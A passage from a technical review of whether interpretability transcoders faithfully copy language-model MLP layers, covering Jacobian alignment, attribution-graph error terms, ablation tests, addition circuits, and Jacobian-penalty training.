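This correction brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, but the reconstruction error remained much higher. Adding a skip connection and further terms for each neuron reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. The pattern was the same in other models. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that much of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction without affecting what the model does.

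Reconstruction error and KL divergence can differ in this way because later layers don't use every direction of a layer's output equally. An error of a given size has the same effect on reconstruction error whatever its direction, but it changes the prediction only if later layers respond to it. Jacobian alignment also gives all output directions equal weight, so it has the same weakness.

The comparison isn't quite even, because Shabalin and Piotrowski trained the linear map partly to lower the KL divergence but gave the transcoders no such correction. Training the same map on the transcoders' outputs would show how much of the advantage comes from the neurons. In attribution graphs, though, the Gemma 3 transcoders had higher replacement scores than neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token.

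The neurons' higher Jacobian alignment, by contrast, came from the version without the correction. That version's derivatives were nearly the best possible for its rank, but its output values were very poor. A replacement can therefore have better Jacobian alignment than a transcoder and still be a much worse copy of the layer.

### Features that write to later layers

Shabalin and Piotrowski also made a preliminary check of two cross-layer transcoders, one for Gemma 2 2B and one for Llama 3.2 1B. For each feature, they calculated the share of its decoder vectors' squared length that goes to later layers. They compared this share with the similarity between the feature's encoder vector and the closest neuron's input direction.

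The more a feature resembled a neuron, the less it wrote to later layers, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Features unlike any neuron typically sent more than 80% of their squared decoder length to later layers, while a group of neuron-like features in late layers sent about half. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a sign that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's own computation.

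That would fit the argument by Lange and colleagues that cross-layer transcoders skip steps, but it is weak support, because a faithful cross-layer feature needn't resemble any one neuron. A neuron can write only to its own layer's output, so if a model computes one concept with neurons in several layers, a faithful feature for that concept should write to all of those layers. This check also didn't measure the Jacobian. Comparing the derivatives of each later layer separately would be more informative, because the shortcut in the XOR network has the right end-to-end derivatives but the wrong derivatives for the second layer.

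### How far the measurements reach

The 0.3 figure comes from one layer of one model, and the wider pattern comes from six per-layer JumpReLU transcoders for the Gemma 3 family. These models are dense, meaning that every token uses the whole MLP layer. Many of the strongest open models instead send each token to a few of many smaller MLPs, called experts. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders for one such model, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, and only about a quarter of the neurons in the layer had a matching feature after ordinary training. They didn't report Jacobian alignment for this model.

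A more relevant measure for attribution graphs would compare $J_{\text{TC}}\,d_s$ with $J_{\text{MLP}}\,d_s$ for each vector $d_s$ that an earlier active feature writes on a given prompt. A transcoder with an overall alignment of 0.3 might do well on this measure if most of its errors lie outside these few directions, or badly if they lie within them. Even then, derivatives describe only very small changes, while researchers who test an attribution graph usually switch a feature off completely or multiply its activation several-fold.

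## Do changes to the replacement model predict changes to the original?

Researchers use attribution graphs to predict what will happen inside a language model if they change one of its features. Each graph describes a replacement model that has been corrected to match the original's outputs exactly on one prompt. The correction doesn't improve the replacement's response to changes. Ameisen and colleagues found that this response was roughly right one layer after a change but much less accurate many layers later.

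### Exact outputs from constant terms

The uncorrected replacement for the 18-layer model picks the original's top token only about half the time, partly because reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer. When they study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add an error term to each layer's reconstruction. If $x_0$ is the input that a layer receives on this prompt, the corrected layer (for a per-layer transcoder) is

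$$\text{MLP}_{\text{local}}(x) = \text{TC}(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \text{MLP}(x_0) - \text{TC}(x_0)$$

The two transcoder terms cancel at $x_0$, but the Jacobian is still the transcoder's because $\varepsilon$ is constant. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt and call the result the local replacement model.

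An exact match on the prompt is no evidence that the transcoder is good. If a transcoder always outputs zero, the error term equals the layer's whole output, and the local replacement model is still exact even though its MLP layers don't respond to their inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an average KL divergence of 0.0014 with error terms and 46.96 without them, on ten samples, and takes the improvement as evidence that its graphs are faithful. The all-zero transcoder would do just as well with error terms. The figure without error terms is more informative, because a divergence that large means the uncorrected replacement gave almost no probability to the tokens the original favoured.

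*DifFRACT* (2026) applies the same method to an image generator and replaces 32 of its MLP layers. Without error terms, the replacement's final image representations have an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original's. With error terms, the similarity on a single generation step is at least 0.985, and the remaining difference comes from rounding. To compute its graphs, *DifFRACT* inserts the stored outputs of the original layers instead of running the transcoders again, since these outputs equal the transcoder outputs plus their error terms by definition.

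Error terms keep a graph's outputs exact even when the original model has changed since the transcoder was trained, but the graph's scores can show the mismatch. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits one fact in a language model and then draws graphs for the edited model with a cross-layer transcoder from before the edit. The replacement score, the share of influence that doesn't pass through error terms, fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact and hardly changed on prompts about other facts. The less demanding completeness score fell by only about 0.06.

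### Testing the graphs against the original

Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs with ablations in the original model. To ablate a feature, they subtracted its contribution from the original's MLP outputs over a few layers, held those outputs fixed, and let the later layers run normally. They kept the attention patterns fixed throughout.

On 20 prompts, each feature was ablated in turn and the change in the model's predictions was measured. A feature's total influence on the output, summed over all paths in the graph, predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did. Both predicted it better than the feature's activation did.

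They then compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much ablating the first changed the second's activation. The average Spearman correlation was 0.72. Spearman correlation compares only rankings, so predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 10 and 1,000. The comparison also ignores signs, so it can't detect a case where the graph shows one feature exciting another that it really suppresses.

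Part of the agreement is also built in, as Ameisen and colleagues point out. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another depends mainly on their decoder and encoder vectors, so it is almost bound to match the graph, whatever the MLP layers do. The transcoder can be wrong only about effects that pass through another MLP layer on the way. For example, if the graph shows feature A activating B and B activating C, the effect on B is nearly guaranteed, so it is the effect on C that tests the transcoder.

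In a third test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the 18-layer model and to its local replacement, then compared the resulting changes in the whole activation vectors at every later layer. They added random vectors, added features' encoder vectors, or changed the activation of an earlier feature. They consider the last the most realistic. One layer after a change to an earlier feature, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Across other layers and kinds of change, the similarity after one layer was around 0.6 to 0.8 for the largest dictionary.

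These two numbers fit together. If the predicted movement is $s$ times as long as the real one and their cosine similarity is $c$, the normalised error is

$$s^2 - 2sc + 1$$

With $c = 0.8$ and the correct length, $s = 1$, this gives 0.4, whereas predicting no movement gives 1. The local replacement model therefore does much better than that baseline after one layer, and the size of its response is probably about right on average.

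### Why sizes fail worse than directions

Over more layers, the predicted direction of movement gradually becomes less accurate, and the predicted size can be badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. Before each layer reads the residual stream, the original model divides the vector by a measure of its length. If a change doubles the vector $(3, 4)$ to $(6, 8)$, normalising by length gives $(0.6, 0.8)$ both times, so the next layer receives the same input. The local replacement model still divides by the old length, 5, and passes on $(1.2, 1.6)$.

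Errors of this kind multiply across layers. If a replacement exaggerated the response by 20% at each layer but got the direction right, after ten layers its response would be about six times as large as it should be. The cosine similarity would still be 1, but the normalised error would be about 27. Even a transcoder with a perfect Jacobian wouldn't remove this problem, because freezing the denominator in the normalisation layers also changes the derivative. The local replacement model then responds to small changes in the vector's length that the original would cancel out.

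Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction error, but the direction of their responses was slightly less accurate, and the size of their responses was further off over many layers. This resembles the decline in Jacobian alignment that Lindsey and colleagues saw as their transcoders grew.

Per-layer transcoders had similar directions to cross-layer ones. Their normalised error was lower after one layer, but with the largest dictionary it accumulated slightly faster after that. Error may accumulate more slowly in the cross-layer transcoder because its paths have fewer steps.

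### Steering in the case studies

These results seem less encouraging than the case studies in the same work, where interventions usually had the effects expected from the graphs. But the case studies were a much easier test, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several related features together, typically by reversing the sign of their activations, and checked whether other groups of features and the output moved in the expected direction. They also tried different ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect.

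Switching features off often didn't change the predictions enough, so the researchers made the features' activations negative. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Reversing the feature that promotes an A in the right position barely affected this answer, so they multiplied its activation by −5. They attribute the weak effect partly to the group for A having only one feature, whereas the group for D has six.

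A test like this can show that a group of features promotes an answer, but it can't confirm the weight of an edge. Choosing the most effective layers also makes a positive result more likely. Ameisen and colleagues call this validation very coarse and say that ideally a graph would predict the effect of any feature, at any layer, on any other.

### Small changes and large ones

Even a perfect Jacobian wouldn't be enough to predict ablations, because it describes only very small changes. In a ReLU layer it holds until a neuron switches on or off. Suppose a layer's only input is the activation $x$ of an earlier feature, and the layer has two neurons:

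$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(x - 2)$$

On the prompt, $x = 3$, so the output is 4 and the slope is 2. Compare two local replacements:

$$g(x) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 2, \qquad h(x) = \tfrac{4}{3}\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

The −2 in $g$ is an error term, while $h$ doesn't need one. Both replacements have the right output on the prompt, but only $g$ has the right slope.

| | On the prompt, $x = 3$ | Small change, $x = 2.9$ | Ablation, $x = 0$ |
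|---|---|---|---|
| Original $f$ | 4 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Replacement $g$ | 4 | 3.8 | −2 |
| Replacement $h$ | 4 | 3.87 | 0 |

The replacement with the correct Jacobian mispredicts the ablation, and the one with the wrong Jacobian predicts it exactly. This is because an ablation depends on the slope along the whole way to zero. The original's slope is 2 until its second neuron switches off at $x = 2$, and 1 for the remaining two thirds of the way, which averages to 4/3. For a layer with many inputs, the effect of a change $v$ is likewise

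$$f(x + v) - f(x) = \left(\int_0^1 J_f(x + tv)\,dt\right) v$$

Attribution graphs multiply a feature's activation by a derivative. In $g$, this product is $3 \times 2 = 6$ for the earlier feature, but removing that feature from the original lowers the output by only 4. So even a correct derivative doesn't reliably measure a feature's total contribution.

Features that are inactive on the prompt cause a similar problem. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive, so a small change has no effect on them and the graph normally omits them. A large enough reduction in the known-person features could activate the "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about real people with prompts about invented ones, such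 as "Michael Batkin".

We therefore can't use the Jacobian alignment of about 0.3 for Gemma 3 4B to judge how well its transcoder would predict the effects of ablations. Shabalin and Piotrowski list this as a limitation, since they measured faithfulness only to first order.

### Two accounts of addition

Addition is a good test case because researchers can run a model on every pair of small numbers and see when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activate a lookup-table feature for that pair of endings, which promotes sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum, for example as near 92. The model combines the last digit with these estimates to answer 95.

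When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened and the size estimate stayed mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself to get the last digit. But suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to itself. The graph correctly showed which part of the answer would change, but not what the new digit would be.

Lookup-table features are partly a consequence of how features work. A feature applies a threshold to a sum of one term from each number, say $p(a) + q(b)$. For any choice of $p$ and $q$,

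$$\big[p(1) + q(4)\big] + \big[p(2) + q(3)\big] = \big[p(1) + q(3)\big] + \big[p(2) + q(4)\big]$$

If both brackets on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be too. A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 is therefore also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step. Ameisen and colleagues say that Haiku's neurons have the same restriction. The argument doesn't apply directly to gated neurons, which multiply two such sums. In a model with gated layers, a transcoder might need lookup-table features that don't correspond to anything in the layer.

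In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied addition in Llama 3.1 8B, which has gated layers, without using a transcoder. They searched for a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the sum. Copying the activations along these directions from one prompt to another should make the model give an answer based on the first prompt's sum. They then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output vectors keep more than 40% of their length when projected onto these directions. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero lowered it only to 86%.

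The activations of these neurons rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The neurons with a given period together write a point on a circle, and its angle represents the remainder when the sum is divided by the period. For 18 + 4 = 22, the period-10 and period-5 neurons both represent a remainder of 2. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons with period 2, which distinguish odd from even sums, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity.

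The model uses the same neurons for questions such as "what month is six months after August?". It first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When Feucht and colleagues copied the intermediate result from questions like this into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never answered with a month. This is strong evidence for the intermediate step because the intervention changes the original model and the predicted result is so specific.

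The accounts of Haiku and Llama are largely compatible. Waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 depend only on the last digit of the sum, while waves with longer periods help determine its size. Arora and colleagues also found neurons for the last digit and the tens digit in later layers of the instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. Ameisen and colleagues consider their features broadly consistent with a wave-based method, although some don't fit it, such as a feature for answers beginning with 95.

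Both models seem to add by working out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum, then combining them. The accounts differ about the components involved. Removing a lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 should mainly affect sums of numbers with those endings, while removing a period-10 neuron should affect sums with many different endings. Because the accounts describe different models, we can't tell from them whether a transcoder has represented periodic components as lookup tables or Haiku works differently.

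### Ablating the transcoder's addition features

Shabalin and Piotrowski connected the two approaches by examining transcoders for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. They selected features the way Feucht and colleagues selected neurons, by how much of each output vector lies in the directions that carry the sum. The wider of their two publicly available transcoders for this layer had 87 such features. Subtracting these features' contributions from the original layer's output lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, nearly as much as zeroing the 28 neurons did.

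Of the 87 features, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 matched less well. Ablating only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, and ablating only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. That is hard to reconcile with the result of ablating all 87, which lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than ablating the 63 alone.

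A threshold could explain this. Suppose the correct answer leads its nearest rival by 10 units, and removing the first group reduces that lead by 8 while removing the second reduces it by 4. Removing either group leaves the correct answer ahead, but removing both doesn't. An ablation with no effect on accuracy doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) recommends a continuous measure with room to rise or fall. The probability of the correct answer would be more informative here than accuracy.

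This ablation also tests only the output half of each feature. It subtracts a vector after the layer has finished computing, so it shows that later layers use what the feature writes, but not that the layer produced it in the way the encoder suggests. Olah's datapoint feature would pass the same test even though the layer contains no such feature. At the repeated input, the layer outputs $(1, 1, 1)$, and subtracting the feature's contribution leaves zero. There is better evidence about what the 63 addition features read. Across all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99, their activations have an average correlation of 0.78 with those of the matching neurons.

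### A larger test with controls

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested transcoder graphs on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models that manage a store of facts about a user. The models extract facts from a conversation, decide whether to add, update or delete stored ones, and answer questions from memory. For each of these operations, Mao and colleagues drew 200 graphs, found the ten features that recurred most, and ablated them on the held-out 30% of examples. As a control, they ablated random active features from the same layers and token position.

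In Qwen 3 4B, ablating the ten features for extracting facts lowered the probability of the model's top prediction by about 70 percentage points more than ablating random features. In the 0.6-billion-parameter model, the difference was close to zero, although features for deciding what to do with a fact already had a clear effect. Mao and colleagues say this negative result applies only to computation in the MLP layers, because their graphs hold attention fixed. Amplifying the features was also less reliable than removing them, so they used the graphs to diagnose errors rather than correct the model's behaviour.

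The held-out examples and random controls make this test more convincing than steering alone. But the graphs select features for their influence, and a random active feature probably has little. A stricter control would use features whose activations or direct effects on the output are as large as those of the selected features, like the baselines Ameisen and colleagues used. The test also compares features, so a graph with the right features but the wrong connections between them could still score well.

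Controls can weaken a result considerably. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* ablated the attention heads of GPT-2 small one at a time. Five had larger effects than both random heads and other heads in the same layer, and the effects held up on new data, but it still wasn't clear that these heads were specific to the task.

### What each kind of evidence can exclude

Evidence of faithfulness is useful to the extent that an unfaithful transcoder would fail to produce it. The small examples show which mistakes each test can miss:

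| Evidence | What it can exclude | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Low reconstruction error | Wrong outputs on familiar inputs | A datapoint feature for a repeated input |
| Low error on new inputs | Memorised cases, and confusion between features that usually occur together | The two different networks for the absolute value |
| Matching Jacobian at one input | Wrong responses to small changes | The replacement $g$, which mispredicts an ablation |
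| Matching effects when an earlier feature is ablated | Wrong responses to particular large changes | The replacement $h$, which has the wrong slope |
| Known ground truth | Any wrong mechanism in that network | Nothing in that network, but others may differ |

Reconstruction error ranks last because it can be low for every unfaithful transcoder in these examples. Independently trained language models show the same gap between matching outputs and matching responses to changes. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) removed sentences from yes-or-no questions and compared the effects on different models. For every pair of models, the effects matched less closely than the answers did.

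Tests using new inputs, Jacobians and ablations have no fixed ranking. A Jacobian for a layer with 2,560 inputs gives as much information as 2,560 comparisons at slightly different inputs, all close to one point. An ablation tests a single direction but moves much further from that point. Researchers could combine some of the benefits of both by reducing an earlier feature's activation by 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% in the original and the replacement, then comparing the signed changes in the layer's output. If the predictions were right at 1% and wrong at 100%, the transcoder would have the right Jacobian but switch its features on or off at the wrong points.

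Ablating a unit inside the layer can distinguish the two absolute-value networks, even though their outputs and Jacobians are equal everywhere. But it requires knowing which part of the original corresponds to the unit, and transcoder features often have no clear counterpart. Cutting the connection between two layers doesn't require matching units and can detect a skipped step.

Known ground truth can provide the strictest test of a transcoder, but researchers mostly have it for networks they built or trained for the purpose. The 28 addition neurons in Llama come closer to a known mechanism in a real language model. They allow a much sharper test than most prompts do, because a faithful transcoder for that layer should reproduce both the neurons' outputs and how they respond to each of the two numbers being added.

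## Does training on the Jacobian make a replacement faithful?

Training on outputs alone doesn't fully determine a replacement's derivatives, so an obvious remedy is to train on the derivatives too. Researchers tried this on other networks years before anyone applied it to a transcoder. In Olah's absolute-value example, training on the derivatives removes the datapoint feature. In larger networks, the gains are smaller and depend on the data. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a language-model transcoder trained this way.

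### Sobolev training

To train a network $m$ to copy a function $f$, Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks*, add a derivative term to the usual squared error:

$$\sum_i \Big( \|m(x_i) - f(x_i)\|^2 + \|J_m(x_i) - J_f(x_i)\|_F^2 \Big)$$

Training a network to match a target's derivatives as well as its outputs is called Sobolev training. The loss uses the training inputs to estimate the squared $H^1$ norm of the difference between the two functions. The target's derivatives are easy to compute when the target is itself a neural network, such as an MLP layer.

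Derivatives let a network learn more from each input. For example, you can determine a straight line from its values at two inputs, or from its value and slope at one. Czarnecki and colleagues trained small ReLU networks on seven standard test functions, and Sobolev training greatly reduced the test error on six of them. The exception was Ackley's function, which has small bumps all over its surface. With few training inputs, the slope at each one depends on the nearest bump and gives little information about the overall shape. With enough inputs, Sobolev training did better on this function too.

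They also used the method for distillation, which means training a "student" network to copy a "teacher". The teachers were agents that played the Atari games Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders, and the students were smaller networks. On game states held out from training, the students trained on derivatives matched their teachers' choices of action more closely, especially when they had little data. The difference was small for Pong.

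These results are about matching values better, but for faithfulness we also need to know how much the extra term constrains the copy. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that for any values and derivatives we choose at a finite set of inputs, some ReLU network matches them exactly. So even a Sobolev loss of zero on the training inputs doesn't determine what a large enough network does between them.

*Global Convergence of Sobolev Training for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2020) proves that training can fit both the outputs and the derivatives of a target function at the training inputs. The proof assumes a sufficiently wide two-layer ReLU network, training inputs that are far enough apart, and an idealised form of gradient descent. The theorem doesn't apply to a transcoder, which can use only a few dozen features at a time and usually can't match the layer's Jacobian at even one input.

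### Noise in place of derivatives

Adding noise to the inputs has a similar effect and doesn't require computing the Jacobian. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) shows that matching outputs on slightly noisy inputs is nearly equivalent to matching both outputs and Jacobians on the clean ones.

Let $e$ be the difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs, and let $\xi$ be random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. For small noise,

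$$e(x + \xi) \approx e(x) + J_e(x)\,\xi$$

When we square this and average over the noise, the cross term $2\,e(x) \cdot J_e(x)\,\xi$ disappears because the noise has mean zero. The last term averages to $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared entries of $J_e$, because the components of the noise are uncorrelated. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|e(x + \xi)\|^2 \approx \|e(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2\,\|J_e(x)\|_F^2$$

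For example, the datapoint feature's output is exactly right at the repeated input $p$, but its Jacobian has a squared error of 6. Noise of standard deviation 0.1 raises the expected output error from zero to $6 \times 0.1^2 = 0.06$, so ordinary value matching would now penalise the feature.

The approximation omits a term for the curvature of $e$, $\sigma^2\,e(x) \cdot \nabla^2 e(x)$, where $\nabla^2$ adds up the second derivatives of each output. Like the Jacobian term, this term is proportional to $\sigma^2$. It is zero where the outputs match or where both networks are linear over the whole range of the noise, as ReLU networks are away from their kinks.

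To train a transcoder this way, researchers would run the original layer on the noisy inputs and use its outputs as targets. With larger noise, the loss no longer approximates Jacobian matching, but that could be an advantage because researchers often test transcoders with large changes such as ablations.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested Jacobian matching on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained a four-layer student network using both a nine-layer teacher and the correct labels. To save computation, they matched only the gradient of the output for the correct class.

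| Training images per class | Accuracy, matching outputs | Accuracy, matching outputs and Jacobians |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 27.0% | 33.4% |
| 100 | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| 500 (all) | 56.7% | 54.6% |

The Jacobian term helped when data were scarce and hurt when they were plentiful. A small student may lack the capacity to match both the outputs and the derivatives, so matching the derivatives leaves less capacity for the outputs. Transcoders are probably closer to the case where the term hurt, because they train on billions of tokens and have limited rank.

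Training can also fail to reduce the Jacobian error. This happened when Srinivas and Fleuret used what one deep network had learned to help train another, with a different architecture, on a new set of images. They suspect that the training signal for the derivatives fades as it passes back through many layers. When they matched derivatives at an early layer, the Jacobian loss fell by 26%, compared with 1% at the latest layer they tried. This should be less of a problem for a transcoder, which has only one hidden layer.

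### Do students use the same cues as their teachers?

Test accuracy doesn't show whether a student gets its answers the same way as its teacher. Wu, Lubana and colleagues studied this in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, using images that contained up to three cues to the correct answer. The cues were a photograph from CIFAR-10, an attached picture of a piece of clothing, and a box of random pixels whose position depended on the class.

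Wu and colleagues used seven datasets, one for each way to include at least one of the three cues. They trained teachers on each dataset and students on each dataset, which gave 49 teacher-student combinations. They tested every student on all seven datasets, for 343 results per training method, and repeated each run with three random seeds. Teachers and students had the same architecture. By removing or randomising a cue, the researchers could see whether a network relied on it.

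With ordinary distillation, students tended to learn the simplest cue. When the box was in both the teacher's and the student's data, the student learned the box and ignored the pictures, as the teacher had. A student could also learn a cue that its teacher had never seen. If the teacher relied on the box, and the student's images had both a box and clothing, the student learned from the teacher's answers that the clothing predicted the class. It then matched the teacher's outputs using a different part of the input. A transcoder can make the same mistake when two features usually occur together.

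Jacobian matching made this less likely. Students learned less about cues that were only in their own data, and in some cases learned more about cues that were only in the teacher's data. However, Wu and colleagues call the effect subtle. Most changes larger than two standard deviations occurred when the teacher and student had different data. Jacobian matching brought their output probabilities closer together when the two datasets were the same, but moved them further apart when one had cues that the other lacked. A different method, which trains the student's internal representation to share information with the teacher's, gave the closest match in probabilities but lowered accuracy by about 40% within the same training time.

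In a second task, the input was a string of bits, some of which selected a part of the string. The answer was whether that part contained an odd or even number of ones. The teacher learned this rule, but in some of the student's examples a simpler group of bits also gave the answer. Jacobian matching helped students learn the harder rule in fewer steps. But if the simpler group gave the right answer in every example, the students never learned the harder rule.

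This failure is surprising because the teacher's derivatives should show that the teacher ignores the simple bits. One possible explanation is that Wu and colleagues matched the derivatives of probabilities, and probabilities barely change when a network is confident. At a probability of 0.999, raising the score for that answer by 0.1 raises the probability by only about 0.0001. A student that made confident predictions from the wrong bits would also have derivatives near zero, so the penalty would be small. An MLP layer's outputs aren't probabilities, so a transcoder wouldn't have this particular problem.

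Wu and colleagues define a mechanism by the cues that affect a network's output, not the steps inside it. By this definition, the two networks for the absolute value have the same mechanism. The experiments therefore test whether Jacobian matching makes a student respond to the right cues, which is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful transcoder.

### Olah's penalty for transcoders

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the transcoder's loss:

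$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

Computing this directly would be very expensive. The vectors in Gemma 3 4B have 2,560 dimensions, so each Jacobian has about 6.6 million entries for every token. Olah instead estimates the penalty from random directions. Let $D$ be the difference between the two Jacobians, $K$ the number of input dimensions, and $v$ a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point in any direction. Then

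$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Dv\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[v^\top D^\top D\,v\right] = \text{tr}\!\left(D^\top D\;\mathbb{E}[vv^\top]\right)$$

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The entry of $vv^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $v_i v_j$. If $i$ and $j$ differ, it averages to zero, because $v_i$ is as likely to be positive as negative whatever the value of $v_j$. The $K$ diagonal entries $v_i^2$ all have the same average and always add up to 1, so each averages $1/K$. The average of $vv^\top$ is therefore the identity matrix divided by $K$, and

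$$K\;\mathbb{E}\,\|Dv\|^2 = \text{tr}(D^\top D) = \|D\|_F^2$$

For the datapoint feature at $p$, restricted to the first three coordinates, $K = 3$ and $\|D\|_F^2 = 6$. The direction $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ gives an estimate of 12, and any direction perpendicular to it gives 3. The estimates from $(1, 1, 1)/\sqrt{3}$ and two directions perpendicular to it and to each other average to $(12 + 3 + 3)/3 = 6$.

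A single direction gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over the many tokens in a training batch. $Dv$ is the difference between two directional derivatives. Computing each takes about as much compute as one more pass through the layer or the transcoder, and doesn't require forming the matrix. Czarnecki and colleagues had used a similar shortcut for their Atari agents, but with random combinations of the outputs instead of random directions in the input.

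### What the penalty changes in the toy model

Olah added the penalty to the absolute-value problem with one repeated input. The datapoint feature disappeared, and he says the penalty basically fixed the issue. The transcoder again had features for the three separate coordinates of $p$, although their weights were still slightly rotated from the layer's weights.

The Jacobian penalty works against datapoint features. Suppose each active feature adds $c$ to the sparsity penalty, and the Jacobian penalty has weight $\mu$. Replacing the three ordinary features with one at $p$ lowers the sparsity penalty by $2c$. But a single feature contributes only a rank-one matrix to the Jacobian, and every rank-one matrix has a squared distance of at least 2 from the layer's Jacobian, the three-by-three identity matrix. The replacement therefore adds at least $2\mu$ to the Jacobian penalty. If $\mu$ is greater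 than $c$, the total loss at $p$ rises, whatever the single feature reads and writes.

The penalty has much less effect on small rotations. If a feature for the first coordinate reads $x_1 - 0.1x_2 - 0.1x_3$ instead of $x_1$, its squared Jacobian error is 0.02, compared with 6 for the datapoint feature. This may be why some rotation remained.

The Jacobian penalty also provides little information about when a feature should switch on. The biases affect a ReLU transcoder's Jacobian only by determining which features are active. A slight change to a bias usually leaves the same features active, so the penalty's gradient with respect to the biases is zero at almost every input. The Jacobian penalty can therefore correct the encoder and decoder weights of active features, but the transcoder has to learn its biases mainly from the output error and the sparsity penalty.

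### Gradient masking

A transcoder might also lower the new penalty without becoming more faithful. Research on adversarial attacks describes gradient masking, in which a network learns to change its gradients, for example so that it looks harder to attack than it is. Olah observes that a transcoder can do something similar with features that have large weights and very negative biases. These features are barely active, so they add little to an L1 sparsity penalty, but they can strongly affect the Jacobian.

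Consider these two features, each with a decoder vector of length 1:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(10x_1 - 9.99)$$

At $x_1 = 1$, $z_1$ has an activation of 1 and a slope of 1, while $z_2$ has an activation of 0.01 and a slope of 10. The L1 penalty on $z_2$ is therefore a hundredth of the penalty on $z_1$, but $z_2$ has ten times the effect on the Jacobian. A transcoder could use features like $z_2$ to correct its derivatives at the training inputs while something else, such as a datapoint feature, produced the outputs.

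The tanh penalty discourages this more because it depends less on how strongly a feature is active. If the penalty is proportional to $\tanh(100z)$, the penalty on $z_2$ is 76% as large as the penalty on $z_1$. With $\tanh(10z)$ it is only 10% as large, so the protection depends on how quickly the penalty levels off. Transcoders that keep only the $k$ largest activations should be harder to exploit in this way, because a barely active feature would rarely be among the top $k$.

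Olah also suggests a further penalty on the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. In the example, this product is 1 for $z_1$ and 10 for $z_2$. The penalty takes little compute, but he presents it as an option in case masking becomes a problem and doesn't report testing it.

### Should a transcoder match the whole Jacobian?

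Olah wants transcoders to match the Jacobian more closely, but not exactly, because of superposition. When a concept is spread over ten shared neurons, he expects the layer's Jacobian to have one large singular value for the concept and nine small ones for the other things those neurons represent. He regards the small ones as an artefact that a transcoder shouldn't copy.

The sparsity penalty could help to leave out the small singular values. In the best case, a new feature can reproduce one singular direction of the Jacobian exactly. If that direction has singular value $s$, the feature lowers the Jacobian penalty by $\mu s^2$ and raises the sparsity penalty by $c$. It is worth adding only if

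$$s > \sqrt{c/\mu}$$

With suitable weights, training would then favour the large singular values and ignore the rest. The rank limit on transcoders is also a weaker objection here, since nobody would expect the penalty to reach zero. But the argument assumes that the important responses have large singular values. In the earlier example of ten perpendicular neurons, all ten singular values equal 1, so no threshold separates the concept from the rest.

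Training might work better if we chose $v$ from the decoder vectors of earlier features active on the same token, instead of drawing it at random, because those are the directions that matter for an attribution graph. In the ten-neuron example, a feature that combines all ten neurons and a feature that copies one of them both have a squared Jacobian error of 9, but only the combined feature has no error along the concept's own direction. Olah's note doesn't test this approach. Using decoder vectors would also make one transcoder's training depend on another's features, which might themselves be unfaithful.

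Neuron initialisation alone raised the Jacobian alignment of the transcoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained, so alignment can improve even within the rank limit. A test of the Jacobian penalty should include neuron initialisation as a baseline, because it is simpler and doesn't slow training down.

### Nobody seems to have tested it on a language model

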